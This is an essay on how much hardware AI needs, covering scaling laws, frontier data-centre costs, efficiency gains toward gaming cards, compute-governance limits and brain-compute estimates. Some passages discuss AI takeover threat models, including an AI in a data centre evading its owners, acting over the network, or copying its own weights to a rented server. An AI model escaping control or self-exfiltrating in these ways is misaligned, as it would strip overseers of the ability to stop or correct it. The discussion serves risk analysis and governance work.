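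Language models have since settled part of this debate. Lenat and Hanson were right that content matters a great deal, since an untrained transformer can't do anything useful. Yudkowsky was right that entering facts by hand would not work. Language models instead acquire content through a fairly general learning algorithm, which is an architectural idea. Hanson's claim about separate tools looks weaker now that one network can translate, write software and prove theorems, although the network may well have learned thousands of separate methods.

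His point about leaks has held up best. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. In Epoch AI's published data, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of spring and early summer 2026 score about 162, within a point of each other. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scores 157. The leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals a little over four months of progress.

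By the 6ND rule, a model needs more computation to learn from more text, and it usually needs more parameters as well.

### What scaling laws added

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues studied how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, depends on the resources that go into it. The loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. The network's proportions, such as its number of layers, hardly mattered within wide limits. That seems to support Hanson, although the same experiments showed transformers beating an older design on long texts.

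Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that remains at any scale. The second comes from the limited size of the model and the third from the limited amount of training text. As compute grows, it is best to increase N and D together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on most tests. The two took similar amounts of compute, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for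 Gopher.

The same formula shows where a lone builder would stand. An RTX 5090 running at its peak rate for a year does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The best use of that is a model with about 10 billion parameters trained on about 210 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.13. GPT-3 comes out at 2.00. So after a year of non-stop work, with a better recipe than OpenAI had in 2020, the builder would still have a worse model than OpenAI had in 2020. (Better data and newer methods would help, but the large companies have those too.)

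Loss is not the same thing as ability, but models that differ mainly in size show a similar pattern on tests. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes in September 2024, and Epoch AI's index gives these scores:

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87 |
| 1.5 billion | 102 |
| 3 billion | 107 |
| 7 billion | 113 |
| 14 billion | 116 |
| 32 billion | 119 |

Each step up in size raises the score, but by less each time. The uncertainty on each score is several points or more, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. The order may not hold between models of different dates, because small models keep getting better.

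Byrnes could accept all of this, because a scaling law describes how a known method improves with scale and cannot rule out a method that nobody has tried. But the laws changed the most likely starting position. In 2008 it was reasonable to think that the world had plenty of computing power and lacked only the right idea. After 2020 a company could predict from a curve that a larger training run would give a better model, and then raise the money for it. Anyone without a cluster now starts far behind, unless they have an idea that more than makes up for the missing computing power.

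### What the frontier costs in late 2026

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend has continued, the largest runs are now around ten times bigger, but developers no longer disclose much about their training compute.

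A run of that size needs a very large data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes one in Memphis that cost $35.8 billion and has as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. The site can supply 946 MW to its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. Both figures are higher than the average power use of the city of San Diego, which is about 800 MW. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

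An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common for training, which makes it possible to compare such a site with minimal hardware:

| Hardware | Size in H100s | Time for Grok 4's training compute, at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 38,000 years |
| One Rubin | 4 | 4,000 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 5 days |

Real training runs at well below peak speed, so all three times are too short, but the ratios between them are about right.

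The companies that train frontier models have many such sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, seventeen times as many as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

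A single training run accounts for only a small part of this. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the rest pays for serving customers and research experiments.

Using a finished model is cheap by comparison. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents, a range reported in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Each agent is one continuously running session of a frontier model. Li and Bye add that if a fifth of that capacity earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue by the hours those agents would run gives a price of roughly $9 to $92 per agent per hour. An eight-hour task for one agent would then cost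 about $70 to $730. This is the price a customer pays, so the cost to the AI company is presumably lower. A task that uses several agents would cost proportionally more.

An individual can afford a day's use of a frontier model, but nobody could train one at home. It is less clear whether someone could run one at home.

### Where the lone start fails

Creating a frontier model on one machine is hopeless with current methods, because a single Rubin chip would take 4,000 years to train Grok 4. Faster chips will not change this soon. A chip would have to be 4,000 times as fast as a Rubin to finish in a year, and by then frontier models would have advanced.

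Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts Grok 5 at about 6 trillion parameters in total. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 3 TB, which would need the memory of eleven Rubin chips or 94 RTX 5090s. xAI planned to serve the model from racks of 72 linked chips.

The owner could instead keep the weights on a solid-state drive and accept slower output. If the model uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-R1, about 5.5%, the computer has to read about 165 GB per token, which takes 16 or 17 seconds at 10 GB per second. A page of text would take more than two hours, and a long agent task, which can easily run to a million tokens, would take over six months.

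Ordinary server memory would be much faster. Some server boards can hold more than 3 TB and read around 600 GB per second, which would limit the model to three or four tokens per second. At that rate, the same million tokens would take about three days. Such a machine would be very expensive at 2026 memory prices, but a wealthy enthusiast could own one. One person could therefore run a frontier model, though slowly, if they had the weights, which the leading companies keep secret.

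An AI on that server could still try to improve by rewriting the software around itself, but it could not retrain itself. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 6 trillion parameters needs 96 TB, the memory of more than 330 Rubins, before training starts. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less memory, but developers do not use them to build frontier models from scratch.

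Time is also a problem. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If an AI tried to train its successor on a few chips, the successor would be out of date long before its training finished.

So a frontier model cannot complete the seed AI loop on minimal hardware, because creating the model requires a data centre, and so does any really large improvement to it.

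### How the stories moved into the data centre

Recent accounts of how AI could get out of control assume large amounts of hardware. In 2013 Yudkowsky still assumed a moderately well-funded project. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe a fictional company, Galvanic, that leaves its new model, Sable, working overnight on 200,000 GPUs.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts with even more hardware. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has data centres equal to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, with 2 GW of power. This forecast was fairly good, since OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of that year, although Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power is about a third lower than OpenBrain's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each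 thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its compute.

An AI in this position does not need to work its way up from a PC. It already has more hardware than any early writer imagined for a seed AI, but all of it is in somebody else's building. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the chips in Colossus 2, and Anthropic and the software company Cursor use some of them. Any of these companies could in principle notice something odd and cut off the AI's access. Governments also know where to look, since Epoch AI finds such sites using satellite images and building permits. None of these organizations would be watching a program on a home computer.

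This helps anyone trying to keep control, but it is easy to overrate. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a data centre has strong reasons to keep its best model running and to give it more to do. The AI can also act over the network while still running in the data centre. Both stories centre on the fear of an AI that is much more capable than its makers and has different goals, and that fear does not depend on where the AI starts. If anything, starting on a large cluster removes the early stage at which a seed AI on one computer would have been weak and easy to stop.

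The change also weakens part of Hanson's argument. He argued against the idea that a small team could start with little and overtake the world. A company with a million chips, thousands of staff and most of the internet's text already has much of the content he said such a team would lack. His point about rivals still applies, because several companies are in nearly the same position.

### Does the need for compute slow a takeoff?

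An AI that starts in a data centre might still improve only as fast as its owners can add chips. In May 2026, Soares and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, debated whether the need for compute limits the speed of a takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

In the economic model in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, adding more and more AI researchers to a fixed number of chips makes progress faster, but only up to a ceiling, because the researchers end up waiting for chips to test their ideas. A ceiling of twice the present speed would make a sudden takeoff very unlikely, but a ceiling of a hundred times the present speed would still allow a century of progress at the old rate in a year.

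Some recent evidence suggests that compute matters a good deal. The evaluation group METR estimated that 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research was due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for this. His figure depends on an assumption about how much compute Anthropic added, so it is better evidence that chips contribute than of how much they contribute.

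Over a longer period, better software could make chips much less of a constraint. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software alone could eventually increase effective compute, the useful work done by the same chips, by about twelve orders of magnitude. If all of that went into reducing the compute needed for training, one RTX 5090 gaming card could do the equivalent of Grok 4's training run in about a second. That number is hard to take literally, and the essay deliberately ignores human obstacles. But even a small part of the gain, around four and a half orders of magnitude, would bring the run down to about a year on the same card.

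## The view that large models come first and small ones follow

A third view, which shares much with the other two, is based on efficiency gains. On this view, a new ability first appears in a large model on a cluster, and then the amount of hardware needed for it falls year by year until one machine is enough. A compact and powerful program may therefore exist one day, as the early writers hoped, but only because people with data centres built large models first.

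OpenAI's GPT-2 was at the frontier in early 2019, and seven years later a person can train an equally good model at home in a few days. The original training took 32 of Google's TPU chips a week and cost about $43,000. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites a program called nanochat that trains an equally good model in three hours on a server with eight H100s, for $73. At that rate, one H100 would need a day, and an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, would need about two and a half days.

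Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down roughly into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips and 8× from better training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses a filtered collection of educational pages. The collection's creators used Llama 3 70B to rate pages, so nanochat, though small, depends partly on a large model.

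### Two effects of better efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the logic of this view. They start with the money *i* that somebody spends on training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions improve, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Any fixed budget, including the largest, also buys more performance each year (the performance effect). The access effect can be very large. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

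Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a constant budget, and some ability X that none of them can yet reach. The large company reaches X after one round of improvements, the firm after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the company and the firm are well past X, so the individual is still behind them.

This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that people can use only models they train themselves. In practice, the largest companies have greatly raised their budgets and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Open-weight releases narrow it by letting individuals use a model before they can afford to train one like it, provided it fits on their machines.

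The leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance soon reaches a limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy. Research and running a company seem unlikely to have such a low limit.

### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long frontier ability takes to reach a single gaming graphics card. For each date, it picked the best open-weight models that fit on the top gaming card of the time. It then fitted one trend line to their scores and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and calculated the average delay between the two lines.

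| Measure | What it tests | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since it is the only measure without fixed questions and shows the longest delay. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for the frontier.

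In Epoch AI's data, one model outscored a much larger one from a year earlier. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% with about 1/67 as many parameters, and users slightly preferred its answers.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, had no newer measurement for gaming cards. The closest to an update is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily on an RTX 5090. (The scores are for the unquantised models. Storing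 them at 4 bits loses one to three points, by the article's estimate.) This shows that progress on fixed hardware has continued, but the article doesn't compare these models with the frontier, so it gives no new figure for the delay.

The best open-weight models are too big for a gaming card, so their lag behind the closed frontier is a lower limit on the lag of models that fit on one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. The lag can be longer on hacking tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. It performed about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older than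 GLM-5.2.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run something as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Osman promotes local AI, so the forecast is probably optimistic. Even if it comes true and AISI's comparison holds, the gaming card will reach that level in about December 2027 at the earliest, some two years after Opus 4.5. A delay of 6 to 12 months may be right for exam questions but too short for long tasks that an AI carries out alone.

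### What falling prices measure

Researchers can also track the price of a fixed level of ability over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. This is better than comparing token prices alone, because newer models often generate far more tokens before answering. They then used the models that offered the best value at each date to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and October 2025.

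The cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 12 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know how much of this came from better algorithms. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore took the trend for open-weight models alone, to remove most of the effect of shrinking profit margins, and divided it by the yearly improvement in hardware prices. The factors in each row below multiply to the total, apart from rounding:

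| Test | Total yearly fall | Competition and similar effects | Cheaper hardware | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

The two algorithmic figures agree, but the one for GPQA-Diamond is quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The algorithmic gain on that test also disappears if all open-weight models are included instead of only the best-value ones. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for other things, such as speed. Someone with one machine can choose the best-value model, so the threefold figure is probably more relevant here.

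Byrnes accepts the threefold figure and thinks most of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Small models therefore improve as large ones do. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold in total since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the later correction to its scaling recipe. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But if he is right, small models would improve much more slowly once large ones stopped improving.

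### The disputed figure of 60 times a year

Estimates for training vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

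The MIRI analysis measures how fast the training compute needed to reach given score levels on the Artificial Analysis index fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, it tracks the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The average decline, weighted toward the better-supported levels, is 57× a year, or roughly 60×, and the median is 16×. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×, so the title overstates even the author's confidence.

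The most obvious problem is noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied much the same method to a different index, got results from 2× to 400× with a median of about 10×, and called the method quite unreliable. MIRI's results for single levels range from 2× to 30,000×. A developer that wastes compute, as Grok 3's may have, can also distort the trend, because the next model then has an easy record to beat. Leaving out Grok 3 and the very large Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44× but leaves the median at 16×, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

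Some of the saving in training is also offset by extra work at inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on tests with an eleventh of the training compute, but wrote about seven times as many tokens. The total arithmetic for the tests still fell by about two-thirds, because the newer model uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

The most important objection for minimal hardware is that these figures include only the compute for a model's own training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and the elevenfold saving leaves out the compute used to make those larger models. MIRI's author argues that this is reasonable, because the larger models exist anyway and developers will use them. That is fair for estimating how soon competitors will catch up, but the saving is little guide to what somebody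 could do without a large model to learn from. Even with that help, the training took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 60 years on an RTX 5090 at its peak rate. Small models of this kind take little compute to run, but their developers still need a cluster to train them.

Small machines may also have gained less from algorithmic progress than even the older, lower estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. Both save more compute at larger scales, so a builder with one chip would have gained less from them than a company with thousands.

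A factor of 3 a year seems cautious for training, and 10 seems reasonable for catching up with the help of existing models. The figure of 60 is best treated as an extreme case.

### How long the delay lasts

These factors make it possible to estimate how long an ability takes to move from a cluster to one machine. Let *R* be the hardware the ability needs at first, divided by the minimal hardware, and let *f* be the yearly gain in efficiency. After *t* years the ability needs *R* / *f*ᵗ machines. Setting this equal to one gives:

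*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*f*)

If an ability first needs 64 machines, it will fit on one after 3.8 years at *f* = 3, or 1.8 years at *f* = 10. The same formula applies to Grok 4's training run, where *R* is the number of years the run would take on one chip at peak speed. The table shows how long it would take for an equally good model to need only one year of training on either chip:

| Starting point | *R* | *f* = 3 | *f* = 10 | *f* = 60 |
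|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 machines | 64 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Grok 4's training, on one Rubin | 4,000 | 7.5 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Grok 4's training, on one RTX 5090 | 38,000 | 9.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

The result depends much more on *f* than on *R*. Doubling the original hardware adds only about seven months at *f* = 3 and less than four months at *f* = 10. This makes a precise answer hard to get, because people disagree about *f*, although *R* is fairly easy to estimate.

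The formula assumes that *f* stays constant and that the owner keeps the same machine. An owner who buys better chips as they appear will wait less. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year for the same money, the wait falls from 3.8 years to 2.9. In 2026, however, graphics cards have been getting more expensive.

The wait for each new frontier model should also get longer, so home training would fall further behind the frontier even as it reaches older abilities. Because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so does the starting *R*. Each year's growth adds roughly a year and a half to the wait at *f* = 3 and eight months at *f* = 10.

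### Cheaper does not mean smaller

A model can become much cheaper to use without needing any less memory, so we can't use the fall in prices in this formula to predict when a model will fit on a gaming card.

In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The price fell by a factor of 45, but V4-Pro is still far too big for a gaming card. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which would fill the memory of more than thirty RTX 5090s. Mixture-of-experts designs and large numbers of users make such a model cheap to serve, but neither helps one person fit it on one card.

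The number of parameters needed to reach a given score is a better measure of memory requirements. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that this number halves about every 3.3 months for the best open models, or falls about twelvefold in a year. A 6-trillion-parameter model needs 94 RTX 5090s at 4 bits. If that trend continued, an equivalent model would fit on one card in 1.8 years.

But this trend comes from five widely used benchmarks, and it doesn't hold for everything a model does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models knew. If knowledge had followed a similar trend to reasoning, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about a tenth of that, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For factual knowledge, then, *f* is close to 1, and the formula gives an extremely long wait.

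### Does it matter if small models catch up late?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes considered two reasons not to care how little hardware an AI might eventually need. One is that larger systems will always be ahead. If a gaming PC can run an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, a cluster can run a far better one, and perhaps all that matters is whether responsible organisations stay ahead of careless individuals.

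Byrnes replied that the organisations with the best AI might not use it to protect everyone else. They might fail to coordinate, find defence harder than attack, or not try. He pointed out that governments, despite their power and clever advisers, have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Whether an AI can cause a pandemic depends mainly on its absolute ability, and a better AI elsewhere does not change that unless somebody uses it for defence.

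I think each side is right about different activities. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage over a competitor can matter a great deal in trading or in court. In computer security, the owners of the best models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them, but in biology the attacker may keep the advantage.

Bootstrapping depends partly on an AI's absolute ability and partly on its ability relative to other AIs. An AI on one PC that sells its work has to compete with better AIs. Copying its own weights to a rented server takes only a certain absolute ability. An AI that reaches today's frontier level on a gaming card in 2029 would therefore find it easy to copy itself, but harder to earn money or break into computers than a model of the same ability would today.

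The other reason is that only the first human-level systems matter. They will probably be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest clusters, and by the time anyone can run one at home, the world will either have been destroyed or have powerful AI advisers. Byrnes replied that the first such system might not need a large cluster, but his reply depends on an algorithm that he expects and no one has yet discovered.

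His other reply is more convincing. Even if good advisers are coming, people still need to think now about what happens afterwards. Advisers can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, and people will have to make some of the choices that lead to that point before the advisers arrive.

### Rules that rely on large clusters

The delay matters to governments that hope to control AI by controlling computing power. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines a possible international regime that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. The regime relies on training needing far more hardware than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so it is much easier to stop somebody from creating a dangerous model than to stop people from using it.

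Efficiency gains weaken these rules in two ways. Training a dangerous model may come to require less compute than the legal limit, so governments have to keep lowering the limit. The cluster needed to train one may also become too small for anyone to monitor. If this continues, Barnett expects control of computing power to become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer GPU is enough to train a dangerous model.

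The formula gives a rough estimate of how soon a fixed limit goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 50 times as much. At *f* = 3, a developer could train an equally capable model below the limit by early 2029, and at *f* = 10 by spring 2027. At *f* = 60, a developer could already have done so in the summer of 2026.

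If a company releases the weights, nobody has to wait for training to become cheaper. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can run the model at once, and the developer can't withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. AISI therefore treats open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. It found that the lag on hacking tasks had shrunk to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones.

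A limit on large training runs could still slow the progress of small models more than the formula implies. If Byrnes is right that small models improve mainly by learning from larger ones, a limit would also leave them without better models to learn from. People would still have the existing open-weight models, though, and researchers could keep looking for more efficient methods. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

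## How little hardware could human-level thinking need?

Small models keep matching what large ones could do a year or two earlier, but this can't continue forever, because at some point a program has no waste left to remove. That limit depends on what is possible in principle, so existing models don't show where it is. No future discovery will bring human-level thinking to a gaming PC if it needs at least a data centre, but if it needs much less, the main obstacle is that people don't yet know how to make the program.

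### The brain as an upper bound

Nobody has a theory of thinking that gives the minimum directly, so people usually estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the human brain's job. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is an old steel one. Working out how many bricks would do the work of the steel might show that 100,000 are enough, but it wouldn't show that 50,000 are too few.

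The brain therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum hardware, but only for somebody who has the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, warned that this software may be very hard to create. He consulted more than 30 experts and stressed that the science is far from settled. His estimates cover only arithmetic. He assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and most of the later argument is about that assumption.

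### Counting spikes

Brain cells called neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which they pass on at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main approach, the mechanistic method, assumes that a process inside a neuron matters only if it affects the signals that the neuron sends. A model can then leave out most of the biology. The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

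FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | about 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives inputs only for the low and high rows. The middle row uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and its result agrees with his best guess of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for this type of model.

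One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, since a computer can do that with one addition. The allowance of 100 FLOPs covers complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The spike rates are lower than in many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 per second. Carlsmith based these lower rates on the brain's energy use. By one calculation he cites, neurons that averaged just 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

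Determining when a neuron fires also takes computation. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as before. He expects learning to fit within this range too, though he counts it among the largest uncertainties.

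He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. An RTX 5090 does a little under half of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, and a Rubin does about 4 × 10¹⁵.

A separate check based on the retina is too imprecise to help much. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and scaling his figure up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, but the networks may well do more arithmetic than the retina's job requires.

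The multiplication also includes no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, regardless of the number of spikes.

### Byrnes's case for one gaming card

Byrnes expects someone to discover a brain-like algorithm, and in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023) he estimated how much hardware it would need. He was 75% confident that one RTX 4090, then the top gaming graphics card, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people had already known about the algorithm and improved it for three years, enough time to remove much of the inefficiency in the first version.

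He started from Carlsmith's formula but preferred the low figures for synapses and spike rates, which gave him 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second at one FLOP each. He thought even this was probably far too much, because it is the compute needed to simulate neurons, and a programmer who understood what the neurons were doing could write code to do the same thing directly. He compared this to a laptop multiplying two numbers, which its processor can do in a few clock cycles. The laptop could also multiply them by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, but that would take vastly longer.

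Byrnes would reduce the requirement by a factor of perhaps 100 for this, though he said he had no justification for the number. Applying the full reduction would bring the requirement down to 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s. He left it out of his main estimate and called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to that bound.

In December 2025 Byrnes added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, but less faithful emulators had run the same games well enough on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. The faster PC had 120 times the clock speed of the slower ones, which is close to the factor he had guessed. But even the rough emulators needed about eight times the console's clock speed, and their programmers knew a good deal about how the console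 worked.

Memory was the harder part of his argument. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take up 100 TB. Byrnes argued that they hold only about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 GB, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reached this figure in three steps:

- Engineers could probably compress GPT-3 to about 100 GB, and it would still contain perhaps a hundred times as much information about grammar, celebrities and insects as any person has. That leaves about 1 GB for a person.
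- At least a tenth of the cortex seems to store this kind of knowledge.
- The whole cortex would then store about 10 GB.

As a rough check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

Synapses calculate as well as store, which could explain why a brain would use a thousand of them per bit. If one piece of knowledge takes part in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also contains a lot of repetition. Each of its hundreds of thousands of small patches probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

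An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 GB about a hundred times a second. Byrnes thought this was very likely enough, especially since people don't use most of their memories at any given moment.

### His corrections

In June 2024, Byrnes corrected his ceiling from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might take 3 GB even after good compression, and Peek also knew phone books.

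He also admitted he had been careless about the difference between the information a brain stores and the capacity it needs to learn. He now thinks much of that capacity may be used to track a huge number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence builds up for one of them. A finished model can drop most of these guesses. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

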